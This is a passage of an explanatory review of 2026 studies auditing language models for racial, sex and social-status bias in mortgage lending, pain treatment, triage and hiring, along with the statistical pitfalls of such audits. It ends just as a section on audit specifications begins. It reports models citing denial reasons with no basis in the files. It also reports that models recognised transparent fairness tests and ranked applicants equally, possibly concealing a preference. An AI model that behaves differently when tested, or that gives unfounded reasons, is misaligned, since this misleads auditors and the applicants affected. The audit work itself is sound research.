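### One application, two neighbourhoods

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested four open-weight models with the neighbourhood as the only cue. Their data came from the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which makes US lenders report applicants' finances, the decision and coded reasons for any denial. They built the matched cases in four steps:

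1. They filtered the 2023 records for California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas down to 42,436 conventional home-purchase applications that lenders had denied.
2. They kept applications from census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people, where at least half of the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian.
3. For each application, they looked in the same metropolitan area for a tract that was at least 70% White and less than 20% Hispanic. They took the one closest in relative income and dropped the application if the difference exceeded a 10% tolerance. This left 8,373 applications.
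4. They showed each application to a model twice, once with the real tract and once with the White one. Only two lines differed: the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area, and its minority share of the population.

The applicant's income, loan amount, debt ratio and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same. Each model judged both versions under four prompts, for a total of 267,936 decisions. The table gives the results under the plain prompt. The average gap is the mean over 15 combinations of state and minority group.

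| Model | Average gap in denial rates, points | Significant in | Denied, Hispanic tracts in New York | Denied, matched White tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 15 of 15 | 54.7% | 34.0% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 of 15 | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 11 of 15 | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 2 of 15 | 20.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in the study, 20.6 points before rounding, for Hispanic tracts in New York. The model approved 45.3% of applications when they came from a Hispanic tract and 66.0% when they came from a White one. That ratio of 0.69 would fail the four-fifths rule if the rule applied to lending. For Black tracts in Illinois, the gap was smaller, at 15 points, but the ratio was lower, at 0.57, because the model approved few applications from either Black or White tracts.

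The average gives the same weight to 44 pairs from Black tracts in California as to 1,690 pairs from Hispanic tracts there. Weighting by the number of pairs lowers Llama-3.1-8B's gap to 10.4 points, which is still large. The three models with clear gaps generally had wider gaps for Black and Hispanic tracts than for Asian ones.

Llama-Open-Finance-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on financial material. Its gap was smaller than Llama-3.1-8B's but more than twice Qwen's, so a lender can't assume that a finance model is safer than a general one.

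### More reasons, and reasons with no basis

The models also had to choose reasons for denial from nine standard codes, such as debt-to-income ratio, collateral or "Other". Agarwal and colleagues compared the codes in pairs where a model had denied both versions. In most combinations of state and group, the minority-tract version received significantly more codes. Mistral-7B had the largest gap in the number of codes, even though there was almost no gap in its decisions. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 codes, compared with 2.56 for the same applicants in White tracts.

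The table shows some of the larger differences, as the share of denials in which the model cited each reason.

| Model and tracts | Reason | Minority-tract version | White-tract version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic, New York | Collateral | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Hispanic, New York | Insufficient cash | 35.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Hispanic, Illinois | Credit history | 57.9% | 49.6% |
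| Qwen2.5-7B, Black, Illinois | Incomplete application | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Hispanic, New York | Other | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The files contained nothing about credit history, savings or missing documents, so a model that cited any of these made a faithfulness error. These errors occurred for both neighbourhoods, but more often for the minority one. The loan-to-value ratio, the file's direct measure of collateral, was the same in both versions.

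The models' reasons also differed from the lenders'. Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's reason codes with the real lender's using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of codes on both lists by the number on either. If a lender cites two reasons and a model cites those two plus two more, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Average similarity ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. For three of the models, it was slightly lower for the minority-tract version, even though that was the version the lender had seen. The extra reasons were therefore mostly ones the lender had not given.

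Denied applicants who are told the reason can dispute a wrong debt ratio or save a larger deposit, but those told only "Other" don't know what to dispute or fix. US lenders must give specific reasons for a denial, so a bank that passed Mistral's codes on to applicants could break this rule even if its approval rates were equal.

### Instructions not to discriminate

The other three prompts each added an instruction to the plain prompt. One told the model to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and not to discriminate. Another told it to ignore the neighbourhood's characteristics, including its minority population. The last gave it the role of a fair-lending examiner and warned that any influence from neighbourhood demographics would be illegal. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

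| Model | Plain prompt | Ignore the neighbourhood | Comply with the Act | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The versions differed only in the neighbourhood lines, so a model that ignored them completely, as instructed, would have had no gap. The instruction halved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, barely changed it for the finance model and slightly widened it for Qwen. The examiner role widened the gap for three of the four models.

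The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for denials. When told to comply with the Act, Qwen gave minority-tract applicants in Black areas of Illinois fewer reasons than their White-tract counterparts (an average of 4.39 compared with 5.21), but cited "Other" in more of their denials (68.1% compared with 41.7%). Under all three instructions, Llama-3.1-8B began to cite credit history more often for minority tracts, although the files still contained no credit history.

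Agarwal and colleagues conclude that anti-bias prompts make the "Other" problem worse across models. Their counts support this for two of the three instructions. Across 60 cases (four models with 15 combinations each), the minority version received "Other" significantly more often in 20 under the plain prompt, 35 under the prompt to comply with the Act, 29 under the examiner prompt and 15 under the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood. Naming the exact information to disregard seems to work better than a general appeal to fairness, though it didn't work well enough for a lender to rely on.

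These results are less encouraging than Bowen and colleagues' success with GPT-4 Turbo. The models are much smaller, and the cue was a neighbourhood instead of a stated race, so they may not have applied "do not discriminate" to it. The prompt format may also have weakened the anti-bias instructions. Agarwal and colleagues used the same chat format for every model, and Llama, Mistral and Qwen were not trained on it. The instructions were in the system message, the part of a prompt that sets standing rules, and models may follow that part less closely in an unfamiliar format. The results for the anti-bias instructions are therefore less certain than the gaps found with the plain prompt.

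### How far the mortgage gaps would carry over

Agarwal and colleagues describe the neighbourhood as a proxy for race, but their prompt directly stated the tract's minority population as a percentage. A model given only an address would have to infer that figure, and might not do so. The finding applies most directly to lenders that put census data in their prompts, and they can easily remove the line giving the minority share. Bowen and colleagues' results with city names suggest that some cues to race would remain.

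The other line that changed was the tract's income. Matching kept the difference within 10%, but the White tracts could still have been slightly richer on average, and a model might treat a loan in a richer area as safer. Changing only the minority share would have separated the two effects, but Agarwal and colleagues did not run that test. An income difference that small seems unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps.

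Lenders had refused every application in the study. These applicants are weaker than average, and Bowen and colleagues found wider gaps for riskier loans, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary pool, where most applications are strong. The prompts also omitted credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the remaining information. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study by Bank of England staff that included credit scores, found nearly equal approval rates for applicants with White and Black names. The decision differed in 22 of 1,500 matched pairs.

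Random changes do not explain the gaps well. The models ran on the least random setting. Any edit to a prompt can change the decision in a borderline case, but such changes would increase denials in some cases and reduce them in others. Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority version more often in all 15 combinations.

Human lenders provide a rough comparison. In 2023 they denied 16.6% of Black applicants for standard home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. Most of that difference reflects applicants' finances. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that observable risk factors leave a gap of 1 to 2 points unexplained, and that risk factors missing from the data explain at least some of that gap. The Llama models' gaps are several times larger, but they are gaps between neighbourhoods, in a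 weaker group of applicants. According to a Minneapolis Fed analysis cited by Agarwal and colleagues, lenders also give insufficient collateral as a reason for denial less often for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants. The models gave that reason more often for minority tracts.

All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and no human reviewed their decisions. A bank might choose a larger model and keep a loan officer in charge. But the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, so a lender that used Llama-3.1-8B for mortgage decisions without human review would risk a disparate-impact lawsuit despite the CFPB's rule change.

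### Pain treatment

Doctors in the United States undertreat pain in racial and ethnic minority patients. The evidence on sex is more mixed, but in one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women received an opioid compared with 56% of men. A language model could learn these patterns from medical text. Young and Matthews (2026) tested for this in two studies, reported in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

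Study 1 used four open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Llama 3.2. Each model assessed six patients with acute pain, such as a kidney stone or a broken thigh bone, and returned a pain score from 0 to 10 and a type of painkiller. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The prompt stated the patient's race and sex in one condition and gave only a name in the other. Young and Matthews compared the other seven versions with the White man's.

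In a pilot, the cases also gave the patient's own pain rating. Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 copied that number every time, and the other two models usually did. Copying would produce equal pain scores for every group without showing how the models judge pain, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour.

No difference in Study 1 was significant after correction for multiple tests. With names as the cue, Gemma rated every other group's pain slightly higher than the White men's. Each group had two names, and almost the whole difference came from Greg Baker, whose pain Gemma rated lower than anyone else's. The other White man, Todd Walsh, scored about the same as the remaining patients. If the study had used only one name per group, this might have looked like bias against White men.

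The researchers also measured how often decisions changed by chance. When they reran an identical name-based prompt with a new random seed, Ministral changed its decision on strong opioids 16% of the time. When they changed both the seed and the patient's identity, the decision changed 19% of the time, so changing the identity added little.

#### Twenty-four configurations

Study 2 covered 24 configurations of 17 models. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as extended reasoning on or off. Three of the 24 configurations used proprietary models. Besides the six original cases, most configurations assessed 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public dataset that a clinician wrote to test for bias in pain treatment. Each Q-Pain case requires a decision on whether to offer an opioid and at which of two doses.

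Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between a White man and another patient. At the usual 5% significance threshold, that many tests could produce dozens of false positives, so they applied a correction across the whole study. Twenty-five comparisons were significant before the correction, and none were after it.

A non-significant result can come from a small sample as easily as from equal treatment. The researchers therefore also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the plausible range for a difference lies entirely within a chosen margin. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain scores were within a quarter of a point on the 10-point scale, and the other was just outside that range. Patients with chronic pain need a change of about two points to notice a real improvement, so differences this small have no clinical importance.

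The opioid results are weaker evidence of equal treatment. Study 1 could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. In Study 2, 229 of 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid were within 10 points, but covering all 238 would take a margin of about 16 points. Some of the apparent equality also comes from models that offered opioids to nearly everyone. For example, Llama 3.3 70B offered the White man an opioid in every case, so it could not have offered one to any other patient more often.

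Six differences remained significant under a milder correction applied separately within each configuration and type of cue. All six favoured Black patients when the prompt stated their race. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. Young and Matthews suggest that later training teaches models to take care when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this.

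#### The same patient, a different model

The choice of model and settings had a much larger effect than the patient's identity. The table shows results from selected configurations for the reference patient, a White man, on the Q-Pain cases when the prompt stated his race and sex.

| Configuration | Pain score | Offered an opioid | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 4-bit, run locally | 7.51 | 74% | 6% |
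| Gemma 3 12B, 16-bit, hosted | 7.51 | 76% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 7.59 | 97% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | 7.96 | 84% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 7.65 | 97% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 8.06 | 89% | 16% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7.90 | 82% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.73 | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (proprietary) | 7.59 | 97% | 26% |

Depending on the model, 6% to 93% of responses gave the high dose, although the pain scores were close. The Q-Pain clinician chose the low dose in all 50 cases. The clinician's choice is not a standard of care, but a model that picks the high dose 93% of the time is very unlikely to be adjusting it to the patient.

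The two copies of Gemma had the same weights and gave the same average pain score, yet one chose the high dose five times as often as the other. They differed in numerical precision, software, host and prompt format, so quantization may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a hospital that tests a hosted copy and then installs a smaller one on its own machines should repeat the test.

Neither study was preregistered. Young and Matthews drafted the six original cases with a language model, and no clinician reviewed them. All 50 Q-Pain cases call for an opioid, so the study provides little evidence about patients for whom an opioid is a doubtful choice, where a doctor's or a model's prejudice could more easily affect the decision. The prompts were short, and the models had to answer in a fixed format. Results from other tasks are less reassuring. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health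 care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. Alibaba offers both open-weight and proprietary versions of Qwen.

### Emergency patients with 32 backgrounds

In April 2025 Omar and colleagues published a much larger study in *Nature Medicine*. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the announcement from the researchers' hospital, Mount Sinai, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Some of the models were proprietary and others were open-weight.

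The models sometimes changed their advice when only the patient's background changed. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that they were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as for other patients. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. Guidelines and clinical reasoning did not support these differences.

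*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later review, reports that the patterns appeared in all nine models, including those with open weights. More care is not always better, because a patient who comes in with chest pain and leaves with a psychiatric referral may have lost time and had the real problem missed.

### Children's triage

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on the Emergency Severity Index, which triage nurses in the US use to decide who is seen first. The scale runs from level 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to level 5, for those who need little more than an examination.

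Aljohani and colleagues used 352 real visits to a children's emergency department. A model first rated each child from the clinical notes alone, then rated the child again with one phrase added, such as a race, a need for an interpreter or a lack of insurance. The prompt listed these details and told the model to disregard them. The researchers dropped one model, a 4-billion-parameter MedGemma without instruction training, because it gave the same answer in all five repeat runs for fewer than 4% of prompts. The other nine models were almost perfectly stable.

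The table shows what happened when the added phrase was about race or language.

| Model | Rating unchanged | Less urgent | More urgent | Moved by more than one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for triage | 95.4% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 89.5% | 0.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 87.4% | 7.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.2% | 6.8% | 16.0% | 3.0% |
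| MedGemma 27B | 59.5% | 31.3% | 9.1% | 29.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.2% | 21.3% | 31.5% | 19.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.3% | 20.9% | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| MedGemma 27B, text-only | 28.3% | 27.4% | 44.3% | 54.9% |

Larger models were not more consistent, and medical training didn't guarantee consistency. The text-only MedGemma changed more than half of its ratings by two levels or more, which could send a child who needs a bed immediately to the waiting room. Consistency depended partly on the type of notes: gpt-oss-20b kept its rating 73% of the time on 245 tidier cases written in the style of a training handbook, compared with 42% on the other notes.

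#### Comparing the groups with each other

These figures measure instability more than bias, because they compare a file with an added phrase to a file without one. A model that changed its rating whenever the notes got longer would score badly in the table even if it treated all races alike. Aljohani and colleagues did not add a neutral phrase, such as the child's favourite sport, to measure that effect.

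They did publish results by phrase for the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, so the groups can be compared. The table gives the number of children, out of 352, whose rating the original model changed. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Added phrase | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 31 | 25 |
| Black | 37 | 30 |
| Speaks English | 50 | 17 |
| Needs an interpreter | 31 | 60 |
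| Stable housing | 64 | 2 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 9 | 55 |
| High-income neighbourhood | 51 | 6 |
| Low-income area | 11 | 30 |
| Private insurance | 65 | 5 |
| Uninsured | 51 | 18 |

"White" and "Black" each changed about a sixth of the urgency ratings or slightly more, with nearly the same net effect. "White" lowered 6 more children's ratings than it raised, and "Black" lowered 7 more, so on average this model did not put children of one race ahead of the other. Housing made a large difference, and the model would usually have given the poorer child priority. "Stable housing" lowered 62 more ratings than it raised, while homelessness raised 46 more than it lowered.

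An emergency department has a limited number of beds, so if homeless children move up the queue for a reason unrelated to their illness, equally sick children with a home wait longer. Some of the other phrases are harder to judge. A triage nurse might have good reason to act faster when an ambulance crew calls ahead or a parent reports danger at home, and the researchers left these phrases out of their main averages.

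Fine-tuning reduced the effect of housing status on urgency ratings. Aljohani and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 cases with nurses' ratings. In this version, stable housing lowered urgency for a net 8 children and homelessness raised it for a net 5, so the gap between the two shrank from 108 children to 13. The fine-tuned model still responded to other added details. When the researchers added that a child was having a seizure, it moved every case to a more urgent level, compared with 86% of cases for the original model.

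The fine-tuned model still gave 10.5% of cases a less urgent rating when told that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend, although crowding doesn't change how sick a child is. Nurses' ratings can also contain bias, and a model trained on them could learn it. A stable rating can still be wrong, so a hospital would need to check accuracy separately.

### Race and social circumstances

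The medical studies disagree partly because they tested different labels. Young and Matthews tested race and sex and found little effect. The largest effects in the triage audit came from housing, income and similar details. Jarrett and colleagues, cited by Young and Matthews, found the same pattern in another triage audit that took patients' outcomes into account. Psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Developers have trained models to be careful about race, and may have paid less attention to phrases such as "no fixed address".

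Omar and colleagues' result for Black patients doesn't fit this explanation. They tested older models and asked for different decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also found across hiring, lending and triage that the way an audit asks its question can affect the result as much as any demographic detail. A hospital that tests only for race and sex could still miss the details that change its model's advice most, such as housing, insurance or a history of addiction. Its own notes will show which of these appear often enough to test.

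## Experiments on the audits themselves

Audits of similar models have found bias against minority applicants, bias in their favour, and no bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists six earlier studies in which models judged applicants one at a time. Two found that the models favoured women or minorities and four found the reverse, although the studies tested some of the same models. The paper also lists a study by Nghiem and colleagues, in which the open-weight Llama-3-70B and the proprietary GPT-3.5 favoured women when choosing among job candidates but gave them lower salaries than men when setting each candidate's salary separately.

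### Rating and ranking

Lukk tested whether the form of the question could cause such disagreements, using 14 models and 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked appeals side by side. Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the appeals differed only in the name, the models usually split the money equally, and the gap between races was $36. The gap was $121 when the stories also differed, which disguised the test.

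Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: the open-weight Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B, and the proprietary GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field, they took 12 invented files that Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) published in *AgentFairBench*. They paired each file with 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The models rated each file from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked files in groups of four, with ties allowed.

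The researchers planned 36 contrasts, making four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's) for each combination of three fields and three formats. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The main test, which the researchers chose before collecting data, was whether Black job applicants did better when rated than when ranked. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

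Some small effects may still be real. Files with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than files with White names in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. That is equivalent to one extra point for about one file in 21. The lending result has a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.074, so it would have counted as significant if it had been the only test.

#### What the study could detect

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their analysis could have found a real gap by adding artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings and checking whether the analysis recovered them.

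| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |

The analysis reliably found the two larger planted gaps but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. Lukk's largest ranking gap was 0.067 positions, and this test doesn't show that the study could have detected a gap that small.

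Equivalence tests, which the pain study also used, provide stronger evidence. Vohra and Ravikiran set Lukk's published gaps as the margins. Their first set of hiring rankings was too small to rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions, so they collected 12,000 more ranked applications. The combined data rule out any penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions. Extending the sample after seeing the first result, which they disclose, makes the test somewhat less convincing than one planned from the start.

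This bound on ranking penalties applies only to hiring. The smallest ranking gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty the size of Lukk's in either.

The reversal might be specific to charity appeals. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's appeals on their five models, both effects had the same direction as before, but neither was significant. Allowing ties may also have mattered, because a model that must rank four equal files has to put one last.

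#### List position and recognition

Applicants gained 0.11 rank positions on average from being first in the list. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex. Chance could explain the difference, so the study shows that list order can matter as much as a name, but not that it matters more.

The researchers also checked whether the models recognised the audit. In a separate session, they showed each model a request it had answered and asked what the request was for, either with a list of options or as an open question.

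| Four applications in the prompt | Model ranked all four equally | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Described a fairness test unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same file, names of four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same file, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different files, names of four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different files, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

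Models nearly always recognised a transparent audit, in which only the applicant's name changes, and they ranked the applicants equally. They recognised the test just as often when only a hobby changed, and again ranked the applicants equally. The equal rankings therefore don't show whether the models had no racial preference or were hiding one. An employer that tests its model with otherwise identical CVs side by side will probably learn nothing from the result.

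The list of options inflated the rate at which models appeared to recognize tests. With the list, models labeled 74% of the prompts in the last group as fairness tests, although those prompts did not compare races or sexes. When asked an open-ended question about single applications, they never described a fairness test, so recognition is less of a concern for audits that present one applicant at a time.

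Vohra and Ravikiran also found a false alarm in their own data. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. Their schedule had accidentally put Black names on weaker files in that part of the experiment, and the effect shrank to 0.01 points once they compared scores on the same files.

Vohra and Ravikiran asked each model for yes-or-no hiring decisions on 120 files with Black names and 120 with White names. Their null result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that Qwen3.5-397B called back Black-named applicants about one percentage point more often, because a gap that small would be only about one file in 120. Vohra and Ravikiran's study also used names as the only cue to race and sex, so it can't rule out bias in response to an address, a dialect or a direct statement of either.

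### The choice of cue

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of signalling a user's race: a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation by someone of that race, or a direct statement. In their 14.8 million prompts, a user asks for medical, salary or legal advice, and the right answer doesn't depend on race or sex. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, the fully open-source OLMo2-7B and the proprietary GPT-5.2.

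In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same happened with gender gaps, also in eight of the nine. An audit using a single cue would have found a different direction for the gap than the majority of cues did 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

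One reason is that models often fail to infer race from indirect cues. The researchers asked the models to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often the models identified a Black user.

| Cue | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 (proprietary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7% to 11.2% | about 0% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
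| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

An audit that uses only names may therefore find no bias because the model inferred little from the names. When Morla and colleagues asked four models about the names directly, however, the models identified the intended race of every name. The model's inference about the user also seems to matter more than the cue. Llama-3.1-8B recommended asking for $427 more when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White, and the cue had no significant effect after accounting for that inference.

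Dialect can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't infer the user's race. OLMo2-7B never identified a Black user from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in those of any other model in the study. Rewriting a question in dialect also changes its grammar and vocabulary, so the model may be reacting to those features, which could still disadvantage people who write that way.

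An audit that only measures what a model associates with a name can't show how the model will treat an applicant, because the model may not act on that association. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), Abdullah X asked eight models to estimate the social status of people with Chilean surnames, then had them score invented applicants with the same surnames. Seven models linked elite surnames to higher status than common ones. In the scoring task, five of the eight models treated the two groups equivalently, to within 0.10 standard deviations, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names.

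### The noise floor

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured noise floors for clinical decisions by running a clinical system built on a proprietary Claude model ten times on each of 16 invented patients. Decisions differed between two runs on the same patient in 8.7% of pairs. The rate was 2.2% for admission to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria.

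They also tested open-weight models at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word.

| Model | Noise floor, default or higher temperature | Noise floor, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 23.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, hosted | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
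| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% |

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee stable decisions. Morla and colleagues sent three identical requests to an open-weight model at that setting and got two different decisions. Testing at temperature 0 can also exaggerate bias in a system that normally runs at a higher temperature. If a name lowers the chance of approval from 51% to 49%, the decision flips every time at temperature 0, but the approval rate at the system's normal temperature falls by only 2 percentage points.

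#### A worked example

Suppose that a model makes decisions on 1,000 loan files. It gives a different answer for 9% of them when the name changes from White to Black, and for 8% when nothing changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues show how the two rates are related. If the model approves a file with probability *p* under one name and *q* under the other, then

expected flip rate = average noise floor + (*p* − *q*)²

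where the noise floor is 2*p*(1 − *p*) for the first name and 2*q*(1 − *q*) for the second.

Most of the flips would probably have happened anyway, so the lender can't conclude that the name changed 9% of the decisions. But the name may have affected more than 1% of files. Because the formula squares the effect, an excess of 0.01 could mean that the name moved the chance of approval by 20 percentage points for a quarter of the files (0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01), or that it fully determined the decision for 1% of files and had no effect on the rest. The excess is only 10 flips, so it could also be due to chance.

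The lender learns more from the direction of the flips. The table shows three ways the 90 discordant pairs could divide, with the McNemar statistic from the hiring audits, which is significant above 3.84.

| Only the White-named file approved | Only the Black-named file approved | Gap in approval rates | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 0 points | 0.0 |
| 50 | 40 | 1 point | 0.9 |
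| 70 | 20 | 5 points | 26.7 |

The flip rate is 9% in every row, but only the last row is strong evidence that the model favours White names. An even split doesn't prove that every applicant was treated equally, because the name might help some Black applicants and hurt others by the same amount. To detect that, the lender has to run each file several times under both names.

The lender should also measure the noise floor under both names. Suppose the model approves a borderline file 50% of the time under a White name and 30% under a Black one. Two runs under the White name would disagree 50% of the time, which is the noise floor for that name. The flip rate between the names is also 50% (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3). A lender that compared only those two figures would miss the 20-point gap in approval rates.

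In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, Llama-3.1-8B split 15% of the pairs, and the split pairs favoured Black names often enough to give a McNemar statistic of 143. A reader who compared only the frequencies might dismiss this result as noise, because 15% is below the model's 21.5% noise floor in the clinical test, although the two tests used different tasks and temperatures.

### Artificial decisions and misleading comparisons

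Some audits test models on decisions that nobody makes in practice. Morla and colleagues labelled each file in AgentFairBench as a clear yes, a borderline case or a clear no. One practitioner in each field reviewed the labels, agreeing with 92% of them in lending, 88% in hiring and 67% in triage. The clinician rejected three of the "clear no" labels because triage determines who is seen first and doesn't turn patients away.

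Vohra and Ravikiran used the same files and also asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to escalate patients. Their null result for that question is therefore weaker evidence than their results for priority ratings and rankings, tasks that are closer to what a triage nurse does.

A test can also miss bias if its cases are too easy. The proprietary Claude Haiku approved 94% of the borderline loans in AgentFairBench, which left few decisions that an applicant's name could change. Llama-3.1-8B approved 56% of the same loans, so they were a better test of that model.

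The comparison with noise can also go wrong when it involves different numbers of scores. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. For example, two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs, and took a spread about 2.4 times as large as evidence of bias. For scores that follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 2.25 without any bias, so almost all of the apparent effect came from the method.

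### Why the results for Llama-3.1-8B differ

Llama-3.1-8B appears in many of these audits, with gaps in both directions.

| Study | Task | Cue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Invite to interview, yes or no | Full name | Black names called back 3.0 points more often |
| Morla and colleagues | Score a job applicant out of 100 | Full name | White men's names lowest, 1.4 points below the highest group |
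| Morla and colleagues | Approve and price a loan | Full name | No consistent difference |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Approve a mortgage | Neighbourhood's minority share and income | Minority-area version denied 12.0 points more often |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Give legal advice | Four cues, tested separately | Black users less likely to get a positive answer, by amounts that vary with the cue |

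The two hiring results agree in direction, but the mortgage result differs from them. Lending itself may not explain the difference, since Morla and colleagues found no consistent gap when the same model judged loan files with different names. But they used only 12 loan files and could have missed a moderate gap.

The neighbourhood cue is a more likely explanation. A stated minority share is harder to miss than a name, and the model may also use it as information about the property's value. The lack of credit scores may have added to the effect. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, which found almost no gap, used names and included credit scores, so it can't show which difference matters. A direct test would give Llama-3.1-8B the same complete mortgage files with only the name changed, then with only the neighbourhood's minority share changed.

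The groups that Llama-3.1-8B disfavours also vary between tasks. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), which tested models on moral dilemmas, the model decided against Hispanic people 27% of the time and in their favour 7% of the time. For Black people, the two rates were too close to tell apart.

These results are compatible because they measure different behaviours. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black job applicants, but a bank can't assume from this that the model is safe for Black borrowers. An employer also can't use the mortgage study to assume that it is biased against Black job applicants.

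### A specification for a sound audit

An institution that audits its own model should cover at least the following:

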